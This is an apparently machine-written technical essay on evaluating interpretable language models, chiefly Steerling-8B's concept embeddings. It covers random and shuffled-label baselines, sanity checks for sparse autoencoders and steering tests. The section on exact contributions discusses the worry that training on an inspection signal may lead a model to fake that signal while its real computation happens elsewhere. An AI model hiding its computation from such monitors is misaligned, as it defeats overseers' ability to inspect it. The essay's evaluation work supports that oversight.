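The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher draws 200 known concepts at random, and a judge rates each token list from 1 to 5 against its own label. The average is 3.80. The judge then rates every list against every label, which takes 40,000 ratings, so each shuffle only has to look up 200 of them. The researcher does this for 1,000 shuffles across the whole sample, and for another 1,000 in which labels move only between concepts in the same field:

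| Invented result | Shuffled across the sample | Shuffled within each field |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating with true labels | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Average of the 1,000 shuffled means | 1.60 | 2.70 |
| Standard deviation of the shuffled means | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Highest shuffled mean | 1.79 | 2.92 |
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Effect size in rating points | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Effect as a share of the distance from chance to 5 | 65% | 48% |

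The p-value is the probability of getting a mean at least as high as the true one if the pairing made no difference. With B shuffles, of which b reach the true mean, the usual estimate is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

No shuffle reached 3.80 in either test, so both p-values are 1/1,001, the lowest that 1,000 shuffles can give. With a sample this large, even a tiny effect gives a low p-value, so the effect size is more informative and needs to be reported too. Half of the apparent match disappears when the wrong labels come from the same field, so many of these invented lists would identify "publishing and printing" without distinguishing academic publishers from libraries.

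The within-field test automates the distractor check from Guide Labs' human study, but applies it to top tokens instead of words from the corpus.

Shuffling names across token lists doesn't work as a control when discovered concepts were named from their own tokens, because those names would fit better than shuffled ones even if every vector were random. A better control is to have the same person or model name token lists from random directions, mix these lists with the real ones, and compare the ratings.

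### Forced-choice matching

Ratings depend on how a judge uses the scale, which makes it hard to compare judges. A matching task, such as the five-concept game from Guide Labs, has a chance level that we can calculate exactly.

Five labels and five lists allow 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 pairings. A guesser has a 1 in 5 chance with each list, which gives one correct match on average, and a 1/120 chance of getting all five right. The full distribution is:

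| Correct matches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings out of 120 | 44 | 45 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

A score of exactly four is impossible, because once four labels are matched correctly, only the correct list is left for the fifth. A guesser gets three or more right about 9% of the time, so one round is good evidence only if the score is perfect. Over 20 rounds, a guesser would average 1 correct match per round, with a standard error of 0.22, so an average of 2 would be very unlikely by chance.

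Guide Labs writes that the game would be challenging with standard models but reports no scores for them. Testing this claim would first require labelled vectors from a standard model, since a random neuron has no label to match. The five concepts also need to be drawn at random, because even if only 1% of Steerling-8B's known concepts had clear token lists, there would still be more than 300 from which to choose an easy round.

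### Untrained models and models without concept losses

A fully untrained model is an easy control to beat in a token test. Its token rows are random, so similar rows don't belong to related words, and any vector returns an arbitrary selection of tokens. The control is useful for measuring how a judge rates such a selection, but it provides little evidence about W.

A model that learned to predict text without any concept losses is a more demanding comparison, and Guide Labs already has some. For its scaling study, the company trained plain diffusion models on the same data as the ones with concept modules, using the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Two of the compute budgets, 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, are the same for both kinds. The plain models have no concept embeddings, but the passage labels are enough to construct a vector for each concept:

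v_c = average hidden state in passages labelled c − average hidden state in all passages

The same judge could then rate the top tokens of v_c. If these vectors scored as well as the learned embeddings, ordinary text prediction and a set of labels would be enough for alignment, and the concept module would have to be justified by its other benefits. If they scored lower, the gap would measure how much the module adds to alignment.

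The closest published comparison is the ablation where alignment reached about 3.7 in one model and stalled near 2.6 in the other. Both models were trained with the concept loss, though, so 2.6 is the score of a less successful training setup, and the score expected by chance could be well below it.

### Random neurons in other models

Guide Labs offers one comparison with vectors not trained to represent concepts. It sampled random neuron directions from three open-weight models, multiplied them by each model's output projection, and found no clear pattern in the resulting tokens. This illustrates why people want better vectors than raw neurons, but it isn't a matched control for Steerling-8B.

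The neurons come from models with their own token rows, so both W and the vectors differ. If one model's rows cluster more tightly, all of its lists will look better, including those for random directions. Later layers would also transform the neurons' output, while Steerling-8B's concepts are directly in front of the projection. The comparison also uses a random sample of neurons but concepts that may have been easy to recognise, and it relies on a reader's impression instead of a score.

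Choosing neurons differently can change the result. Geva and colleagues' annotators found patterns covering 37% of the top tokens for vectors in GPT-2's feed-forward layers, so a finding of "no clear pattern" doesn't apply to ordinary models in general.

A fair comparison would use only Steerling-8B and would compare token lists from known concepts, discovered concepts, the model's own neurons and covariance-matched random directions. All the lists would be computed with the same W and have the same length, and the judge wouldn't know which list came from which source.

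### What the alignment score lacks

Guide Labs reports the alignment score of 3.77 without any of the controls in the first table. It gives no rating for random directions, token rows, shuffled labels, neighbouring labels, an untrained model or a model trained without the concept losses. Several of these would have taken almost no extra work. The team ran its interpretability measures every 50 billion tokens of pretraining, so scoring the model before its first training step would have added one more point to an existing plot.

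The missing chance level makes the score hard to interpret. One way to express it is

(score − chance) / (5 − chance)

A score of 3.77 is 65% of the way from chance to a perfect score if wrong labels average 1.5, and 47% if they average 2.7.

The claim that alignment improves with scale needs a baseline for each model size. Ratings for neighbouring labels might rise along with ratings for the true ones. Larger models would then be better at capturing a concept's general subject area but no better at separating the concept from similar ones. The published curves don't show whether this is happening or whether the match to the concept itself is improving.

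### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Work on sparse autoencoders shows how much a null baseline can change the reading of good scores. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the feature's vector. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions:

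- In the frozen decoder, every feature vector keeps its random starting value.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the vectors can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when features are active stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They tested these on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, training each SAE on 500 million tokens of text. The table gives their results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of 26 in Gemma. Probing measures how well the single most predictive feature identifies a topic or sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

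| Measure | No-skill level | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0 | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.5 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on an automatic interpretability test, and the trained one scored 0.90. In this test, a language model described each of 200 features from the texts that activated it most, and another instance used the description to predict which other texts would activate the feature. Half of those other texts activated it, so guessing would score 0.5. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

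Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that the usual measures can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The probing result supports this well. The frozen-decoder baseline achieves 87% of the trained SAE's gain over guessing, probably because a search through 73,728 features is bound to find one that happens to track the topic.

The editing result is weaker than it looks. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score 0.5, which the table lists as the no-skill level. Measured from that level, the frozen decoder's gain is only a quarter of the trained SAE's. At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so their closeness to the baselines there mostly shows that the edits barely worked.

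The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing, but its vectors aren't fully random, so only the fully frozen decoder is a proper null for a token test. A vector can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and 0.6 with a real feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If the feature's own tokens were 12 standard deviations above the mean on its list, they would be about 7 above the mean on the mixed vector's list, well above the 4.4 that chance produces.

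In that version, the frozen decoder's vectors are random, so their token lists would be no better than those of other random directions, even if the texts that activate each feature have an obvious theme. Comparing the lists with a null baseline could therefore detect a failure that probing almost misses, at least near the end of the network, where W gives a reliable reading.

The choice of random distribution also mattered. Matching the covariance of real activations raised the frozen decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 but lowered the frozen encoder's from 0.48 to 0.11. Anyone who tries only one kind of random vector may get a baseline that is too easy to beat.

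Korznikov and colleagues anticipate the objection that SAEs may represent concepts with groups of features instead of single ones. When a probe could use five features, the best frozen version was still only 3.0% to 7.9% behind the trained SAEs. Their own significance tests provide a stronger objection. Across three training seeds, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so training clearly has some effect. The researchers accept this, since they call their results a critique of how people evaluate SAEs and not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

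They also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a vector corresponds to anything the model uses, which is one reason to check its tokens separately.

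### Features from random transformers

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE, whereas Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each: the trained model, the model before its first training step, and models with weights redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained ones. One of the redrawn versions kept the trained input embeddings and output projection. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

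For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of each feature and then judged whether the tokens highlighted in a text fit that description. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped at every layer tested, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. An SAE can evidently find describable features even in an untrained network.

The features weren't the same, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, using the entropy

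H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature active only on "Penguin" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on "Penguin", "Wiley", "ISBN" and "paperback" has 2 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers. In random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise, because most features responded to one token or a few.

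Such features could easily pass a token test if the embeddings are trained. In a model like Steerling-8B, which uses the same matrix at the input and the output, a feature that detects "Penguin" in an early layer may point along that token's row in the matrix. Its top-token list would then contain the neighbours of "Penguin", even if every layer in between had random weights. The controls should therefore include single token rows.

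Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that did find differences between trained and random models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated the two in models with one layer. Heap and colleagues' own results partly agree, since randomised versions of the small Pythia models scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the other study, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be a special case, because words already divide text into sparse, meaningful units before a network processes it, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the input.

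Their evidence comes from one family of models and mainly one explaining model, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from training. The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title points more directly to the metrics as the problem.

### Selection

Even a good null baseline is misleading if the real token lists were selected in a way the random ones were not. Suppose one random direction in a thousand produces a list that looks like a concept. Then about 100 of 101,196 meaningless vectors would produce such lists, twice the 50 discovered concepts that Guide Labs published as examples. The published lists may well be typical, but confirming that would require a random sample.

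Guide Labs draws its sample of known concepts at random, which is the most important safeguard. A researcher should also publish the sample and list any concepts left out, with the reasons. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, scored only features that were active at least occasionally, and reported that this excluded at most about 1% of features in any version.

Choosing the list length after seeing the ratings also inflates them. If someone rates each list at three lengths and keeps the best rating, and each rating has an independent error of half a point, the average rises by about 0.4 points by chance alone. The errors would be less independent in practice because the lists overlap, but the bias would remain. The simplest fix is to choose the list length, k, before looking at any tokens. Anyone who tries several values can report the results for all of them, or pick the best k for the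 random vectors in the same way.

Searching for a concept by keyword is also a form of selection. Classmethod looks for vectors with a chosen keyword among their top tokens, so when the keyword is "ISBN", finding it in the resulting list is not evidence that the vector represents ISBNs. The other tokens in the list are better evidence, as are passages where the concept is active.

A second judge should rate the controls as well as the real lists. If it scores every list half a point higher, the baseline will rise too, and the effect size will stay about the same. The judge's instructions can also give away answers. Guide Labs' prompt uses "academic publishers" as its example and names tokens that fit, so the sample should exclude Guide Labs' publishing concept.

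When people rate some of the same lists to check the judges, calculating the correlation among the real lists alone would show whether a judge can distinguish a good concept from a mediocre one. A judge that gives every real list a 4 and every random list a 1 can't make that distinction, but its ratings will still correlate strongly with people's ratings over the whole set.

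## Whether the tokens predict what the vector does

A token list can outperform every control and still be a poor guide to what the vector does in a running model. Later layers transform the vector, other vectors add to it, and each token the model writes affects the rest of the text. The direct way to check the list is to add or subtract the vector and read what the model writes.

### Steering as a test

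A prompt with no subject of its own makes the vector's effect easier to see. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used "Things to know before you start:" followed by the number 1. Without steering, Steerling-8B continued with advice on installing games on a Mac. If the same prompt led to advice on book contracts with the publishing vector added, the vector would be the likely cause.

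To steer the model, Madsen and colleagues scale a concept embedding to unit length, e_c = K_c / ‖K_c‖. They add it to the hidden state at every position that still holds a mask, in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

h → h + γ e_c

Here γ is the steering strength, which is negative for suppression.

If injecting the vector makes its listed tokens more common, much of that effect is built in. The last injection comes just before the concept module, whose three parts always add up to h, so the injected vector reaches W intact. The logits for "ISBN" and "Penguin" will therefore rise even if the vector has nothing else to do with publishing.

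A better measure is whether the text expresses the concept in words other than the plotted top tokens. "Her second novel comes out in May, and the first print run has already sold out" is about publishing but contains none of those tokens. "ISBN 978 Press Penguin" contains four of them but is not a meaningful sentence. The judge in Madsen and colleagues' steering test is instructed to go by meaning, so it can credit the first text. However, it also sees any top tokens in the text and may give credit for those. Deleting them before the judge reads the text would separate the two effects.

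### How hard to push

Madsen and colleagues calibrate γ separately for each concept:

γ = τ / max_y (e_c · W_y)

Here τ is a fixed target for the largest logit shift. With τ = 5, a publishing vector whose highest score at unit length is 2 gets γ = 2.5, and a formal-tone vector whose highest score is 0.5 gets γ = 10.

So the vector with the flatter list gets a push four times as large, which moves the hidden state further from those that occurred in training. That alone may make the text incoherent. If a study finds worse steering for concepts with flat lists, the cause could be the calibration rather than a failure of those vectors to represent their concepts. Testing every concept at several strengths would help separate these explanations.

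The formula also covers only one injection. If the vector enters at ten layers and the later layers pass it on unchanged, the top token's logit rises by 10τ. Later layers can also amplify or cancel the vector. The target τ makes concepts more comparable, but it isn't the final shift in the logit.

A fair test would include two random control vectors, one with the same top logit shift as the publishing vector and one with the same length. Suppose the publishing vector's top score is 12 standard deviations above the mean. A random vector with the same spread of scores usually has a top score 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, so it needs a push 2.7 times as long to reach the same τ. That push may damage the text more just because it is longer.

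### Subtracting the publishing concept

The top-token list only partly predicts what suppressing a concept does. It shows that subtracting the publishing concept will make "ISBN" less likely, but only the full ranking shows that plain subtraction will also make "breakpoints" more likely, because its score is negative. Guide Labs prevents this with a ReLU gate, which subtracts only positive scores.

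However, the gate applies only to the logits. Madsen and colleagues combine it with an ungated negative injection into the hidden state, and the direct effect of that injection still raises "breakpoints". Their plot shows the gated version leaving such tokens unchanged, so it appears to cover only the logit step. The combined effect of the two steps has to be checked in the generated text.

Suppressing the listed tokens also doesn't remove the concept. The gate lowers "ISBN" and "Penguin" by construction, so their absence doesn't show that the model has stopped writing about publishing. It could still describe print runs and royalties. A useful test would give the model a prompt that invites the subject, such as a question about where to send a manuscript, and have a judge decide whether the answer still discusses publishing.

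Nguyen describes another kind of suppression, which removes a concept's contribution inside the concept module. This works only if the residual keeps its old value, because recalculating the residual after the edit would put back exactly what the edit removed.

### Steerling-8B's steering scores

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model generated 128 tokens from a fixed prompt, and Mistral gave the text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. For comparison, they put the concept's label and description in the prompt instead of steering. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

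| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After a 10-billion-token trial of mid-training | Steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| The same trial with steering phases | Steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final mid-trained model | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

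Adding the vectors clearly has an effect related to their labels. It raised the concept score from almost zero to a little over 1, which the judge's scale defines as present but weak or indirect. Steering also scored higher than prompting, but the model had no instruction tuning, so it may have responded unusually poorly to a label in the prompt.

Madsen and colleagues call the loss of quality under steering substantial, and it is when compared with prompting. But the unsteered text scored only 1.108, so steering itself lowered the score by 0.136. The fixed prompt seems to produce mediocre text even without steering.

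The two trial runs used the same mathematics-heavy data, but only one included the steering phases, whose loss rewards the model for producing a concept's characteristic tokens. The run without those phases raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208. Including them added another 0.036, which could easily be noise with 72 concepts, and raised quality by 0.150. Naming tokens in the loss therefore had little visible effect on how strongly the text expressed a concept, and the phases mostly improved how well the model wrote while being steered.

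The averages also obscure imbalances within individual texts. If one text scores 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, although neither text is useful. Madsen and colleagues also calculated the harmonic mean for each text before averaging. This gave 0.963 for the final model, compared with 1.148 when they averaged first, so some texts scored much better on one measure than on the other.

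An earlier test by Nguyen covered 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The unsteered text scored much higher on quality than in the later test, which suggests easier prompts or different settings, so the rise in the steered concept score from 0.783 to 1.247 between the two tests doesn't measure progress. If Nguyen's judge also used whole numbers from 0 to 2, an average of 0.783 means that between 22% and 61% of the steered texts showed no sign of the concept.

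Guide Labs reports in *Alignment Without Retraining* that its interventions cut the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29% on prompts that ask for harmful content. The company combined two methods: suppressing particular concepts, and copying the whole pattern of concept activations from a refusal onto the new answer. Copying could work even if every concept had the wrong label, because the pattern came from a refusal. The post gives a single figure for both methods, and only a separate figure for suppression would bear on whether the labels and their tokens had picked out the right concepts.

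### Alignment and steering, concept by concept

If a concept's top tokens predict what its vector does, concepts with better alignment ratings should steer better. Guide Labs hasn't shown this. The steering results in Madsen and colleagues' paper are averages over concepts, and none of the steering tables lists individual concepts' steering scores alongside their alignment ratings.

Even the averages don't move together much. Between the pretrained and mid-trained models, the concept score under steering rose by 16%, while average alignment went from 3.73 to 3.77. The pretrained model averaged 3.73 even though about a third of concepts never became active in its concept module at any injection strength. The paper doesn't make clear whether this is a third of all the concepts tested or only of the less frequent ones.

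If the detector misses the injected vector, the vector still affects the output because the residual carries it to W. "ISBN" would rise, but the model's breakdown of its own output would attribute this to the residual or some other concept instead of publishing, which may be worse for an auditor than a vector that does nothing.

A direct test would rate each concept's token list, steer with the same concept and score the effect, then correlate the two scores. With 72 concepts, an observed correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.58, so the test could detect a link but not measure its strength precisely. Several hundred concepts would give a more precise estimate. The analysis would also have to control for concept frequency, because a rare concept gets less training for both its embedding and its detector, and this could produce a correlation even if the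 tokens did not predict the effect. Different judges should give the two scores, since Mistral currently gives both. The test should use the pretrained model, because mid-training rewarded the model for producing listed tokens under injection.

A failed steering test isn't conclusive either, because the result can depend heavily on which token's hidden state is used to obtain the vector. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They obtained each vector by comparing the model's hidden states on prompts with and without an instruction that evokes the concept, such as speaking as someone afraid of marriage. Using one formatting token near the end of the prompt, they could steer 74.5% of fears, but using another, only 10.3%. For moods the second token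 worked better, at 99.0% compared with 72.5% for the first.

Their full method chooses tokens and layers by how strongly they attend to the instruction, and it steered about 95% of the concepts, compared with less than half for earlier methods. Many concepts had looked impossible to steer only because the vector was poor or was added in the wrong place. Steerling-8B doesn't require extracting a vector, because the embedding is a fixed part of the model, but someone still has to choose the layers and the strength.

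This sensitivity could be used to test whether token lists predict a vector's effects. Davarmanesh and colleagues' procedure yields several vectors for the same concept, only some of which steer the model. If the vectors that steer also have better token lists, the lists predict effects. The comparison would hold the concept fixed, so differences in frequency or vocabulary couldn't explain the result.

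### Why a list can miss the effect

A short list of top tokens leaves most of a vector undetermined. The exact scores of ten tokens give ten linear equations for the 4,096 entries of a concept embedding, so the vectors that give those tokens the same scores fill a space of 4,086 dimensions. Many of these vectors would rank other tokens higher, but very different vectors can still produce the same list. All 100,281 scores together would normally determine the vector. Even then, two vectors with nearly identical scores could differ in directions that barely change the scores W produces but that earlier layers use.

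In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi and colleagues (2022) studied continuous prompts, which are vectors that replace the words of an instruction at the model's input. Training adjusts the vectors until the model performs a task, such as classifying the sentiment of a review. People had hoped to read such a prompt by replacing each vector with its nearest token. Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts to do a task while keeping them close to the tokens of an arbitrary text. They found prompts that came within 2% of the best accuracy even though their nearest tokens described a different or even contradictory task. The effect was stronger in larger models.

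They searched for misleading prompts, so their result shows that such vectors exist, not that training usually produces them. The vectors also enter at the first layer, so the whole network can act on a small difference between a vector and its nearest token. A concept embedding injected halfway through the network still has later layers that can do this, but one placed directly before W has none.

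*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) found that when a model is given a few examples of a task, such as words with their opposites, a small number of attention heads carry a compact summary of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the hidden state made the model perform the task on a new word without examples. When Todd and colleagues multiplied the vectors by the output projection, the top-scoring tokens often reflected the possible answers. The vector for naming capitals, for instance, favoured city names.

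They then built new vectors to match the tokens of the originals and put those into the model instead. The copies didn't work as well, so the tokens didn't contain enough information to reconstruct the function. This makes sense for capitals, because a vector that promotes "Paris", "Madrid" and "London" equally can't determine which is right for Spain. The original must also affect how later layers process the country's name. Rebuilding a vector from its tokens is a good test for concept embeddings too, since it shows how much of the effect the tokens account for.

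Some vectors have almost no token list at all and still affect the output. Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons that write mostly in directions that the output projection ignores. They work through the normalisation just before it. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4, 0), and the model divides it by its length and multiplies it by 10 before applying W. The rows for "Penguin" and "Wiley" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so their logits are 6 and 8. Adding the vector (0, 0, 12) raises the length from 5 to 13:

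| | "Penguin" | "Wiley" | Odds of "Wiley" against "Penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| After | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Adding the vector greatly lowers the model's confidence in its choice, even though multiplying the vector by W gives a score of zero for both tokens, which would suggest that it has no effect.

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. The top tokens for such a neuron might be "the", "of" and "and", which would suggest the label "function words", but its role is to move the prediction towards or away from the general frequencies of words. In Steerling-8B, nothing normalises the sum that goes into W, so a concept embedding that W maps to zero would have no effect there. If it were injected into an earlier layer, it could still have an effect through the normalisation in later layers.

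The opposite mistake is to reject a list because its tokens look wrong to people. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) taught models new words for concepts such as flattery or incorrect answers by training one new input embedding for each word and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They then asked the model what a new word meant and tested the answer by putting it into a prompt in place of the word. Some answers included what they call machine-only synonyms, which look unrelated to the concept but affect the model's behaviour in a similar way to the new word.

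Those synonyms came from the model's own descriptions, not from the output projection, so they don't show how often a strange token list is accurate. But they do mean that tokens rated low by a person or an LLM judge may still predict the effect. An easy check would be to put the odd tokens into a prompt and compare the result with steering.

### Where tokens and effects agree

The best support for token lists comes from vectors that researchers chose by their tokens and then altered. Hong and colleagues (2024) did this for a benchmark called ConceptVectors, in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They multiplied feed-forward vectors in two open models by the output projection and looked for token lists that clearly expressed one concrete concept. When they damaged the chosen vectors and questioned the models, the models had lost knowledge about those concepts,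 while their answers on other subjects were much less affected.

This is stronger evidence than steering towards the concept, because it tests the model's knowledge with questions and doesn't just count words from the list. It also shows that tokens can identify a vector that affects the model in ordinary use, without being injected at an unusual strength.

The benchmark's hundreds of concepts were selected from a far larger number of vectors for their exceptionally clear lists, so the results don't show what to expect from a typical vector, or from one rated 3 out of 5. Finding out would require damaging vectors across the whole range of list quality, including those with incoherent lists, and checking whether the loss of knowledge follows the ratings. The benchmark also favours concrete subjects, such as people and fictional worlds, over concepts like formal tone, which has no set of facts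 to ask about.

Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. Park and colleagues' gender vector turned "king" into "queen", and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on tokens identified the effects of features better than descriptions based on activating texts. Both results also fit the view that token lists work best for vectors that act near the end of the network and directly affect particular words. Steerling-8B's known concepts are of this kind when they act from inside the concept module, but their effects are harder to predict when they act from an earlier layer.

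### Concept leakage

A vector can map onto the right tokens, steer towards the right subject and still encode something not covered by its label. This is concept leakage, such as the earlier "sports" vector that also encodes gender. Leakage can occur in the embedding or in the activations, but a token list can reveal it only in the embedding.

If the sports embedding points partly towards "he", that token's score will rise a little whenever the concept is active. The increase may be too small to put "he" in the top ten tokens, but the enrichment test described earlier could detect it by checking whether masculine pronouns as a group rank unusually high for the embedding.

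Leakage through activations is harder to see. Suppose the embedding for swimming is (1, 0.3) and the one for rowing is (1, −0.3), where the first entry promotes sports words and the second promotes "he". Sports words top both token lists. If both concepts have an activation of 0.5, the sum is (1, 0), which has no effect on "he". With activations of 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is (1, 0.18), which promotes "he". The model can encode gender by changing the balance between two sports, and a reader of the activations would think only that the text had more to do with swimming. With over 130,000 concepts, the model can do this in a great many ways.

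Text prediction encourages codes that carry extra information in the concept activations. Replacing activations with labels during pretraining limits these codes, since a label can't carry that information. Mid-training phased out the replacement, but it also limited each prediction to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts, which leaves less room for codes spread over thousands of small activations. Known Concept Alignment can't show which change mattered more, because it uses only the embeddings.

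To test for leakage through activations, a researcher could write pairs of sports reports that differ only in the athlete's gender and compare the activations of the sports concepts. A consistent difference would suggest leakage, or a real link in the training text between gender and particular sports. To see whether the model uses the difference, the researcher could swap the activations between the two versions and check whether the pronouns in the output change.

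### What exact contributions settle

In the forum post *simulus shortform*, simulus objects to how Steerling-8B was trained, calling training concept activations to agree with labels an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model learns to produce the right signal while the computation that determines its output happens elsewhere.

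Guide Labs bases its answer on the linear output projection, which makes each concept's contribution to each logit exact. One of Madsen and colleagues' conditions for a faithful explanation is agreement, which requires the predicted change in a logit to match the change an intervention produces, within some tolerance. For an edit inside the concept module, the two changes match exactly.

This answers part of the objection. A concept with a large contribution is part of the computation that produces the logits. If you remove its contribution and keep the other terms fixed, the logits change by exactly the stated amount.

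The concept contributions and the residual would add up exactly to the logit for any embeddings, because the residual makes up the difference. Suppose the logit for "ISBN" is 8, with 3 from the publishing concept, 4 from other concepts and 1 from the residual. If we replace the publishing embedding with a random vector that contributes −0.5, the residual becomes 4.5 and the total is still exactly 8, even though the entry labelled "publishing" is now meaningless. So an exact sum isn't evidence that the embeddings are the right ones.

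The size of the residual is better evidence, and Guide Labs cites it for this purpose, arguing that editing concepts changes the output because most of the prediction passes through them. Its figure of over 84% needs some care, however. The measure in Madsen and colleagues' paper takes the absolute values of the known, discovered and residual contributions before adding them up:

concept share = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

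If the known part adds 10 to a logit, the discovered part subtracts 9 and the residual adds 1, the concept share is 19/20, or 95%, even though the two concept parts together add only 1, the same as the residual. The independence loss should discourage the known and discovered parts from cancelling systematically, but the share alone can't rule out such cancellation. The model also keeps most of its benchmark performance without the residual, which is more convincing evidence because it comes from an intervention. Together, these results make it unlikely that the concept layer as a whole does nothing, which was the strongest version of simulus's worry.

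The contributions don't show whether a particular label is right. In the breakdown of Steerling-8B's answer to the question about putting all one's savings into one stock, "Risk and Danger" contributed 0.017 and "Small Number Representations" contributed 0.0085. The second could reflect the phrase "one stock", the numbered list in the answer, or information that has leaked into a concept with an unhelpful name. The contribution is calculated the same way in all three cases. Changing the prompt to mention several stocks, or asking for an answer without a list, would help distinguish them.

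Exactness also holds only for injections at the concept module, not for those into earlier layers. Madsen and colleagues' definition also requires validity, meaning that training must have prepared the model for the intervention. By their account, pretraining hadn't done so for injections. The steering phases addressed this, but the later steering scores are ratings of the text, not comparisons of predicted and observed logits.

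That comparison would be simple to run. For each concept, a researcher would multiply the embedding by W to predict the change in every logit, inject the embedding at one layer, record the actual changes over many contexts, and correlate them with the predictions. Repeating this at each layer would show how far from the output projection a token list still usefully predicts the embedding's effect, and for which concepts.
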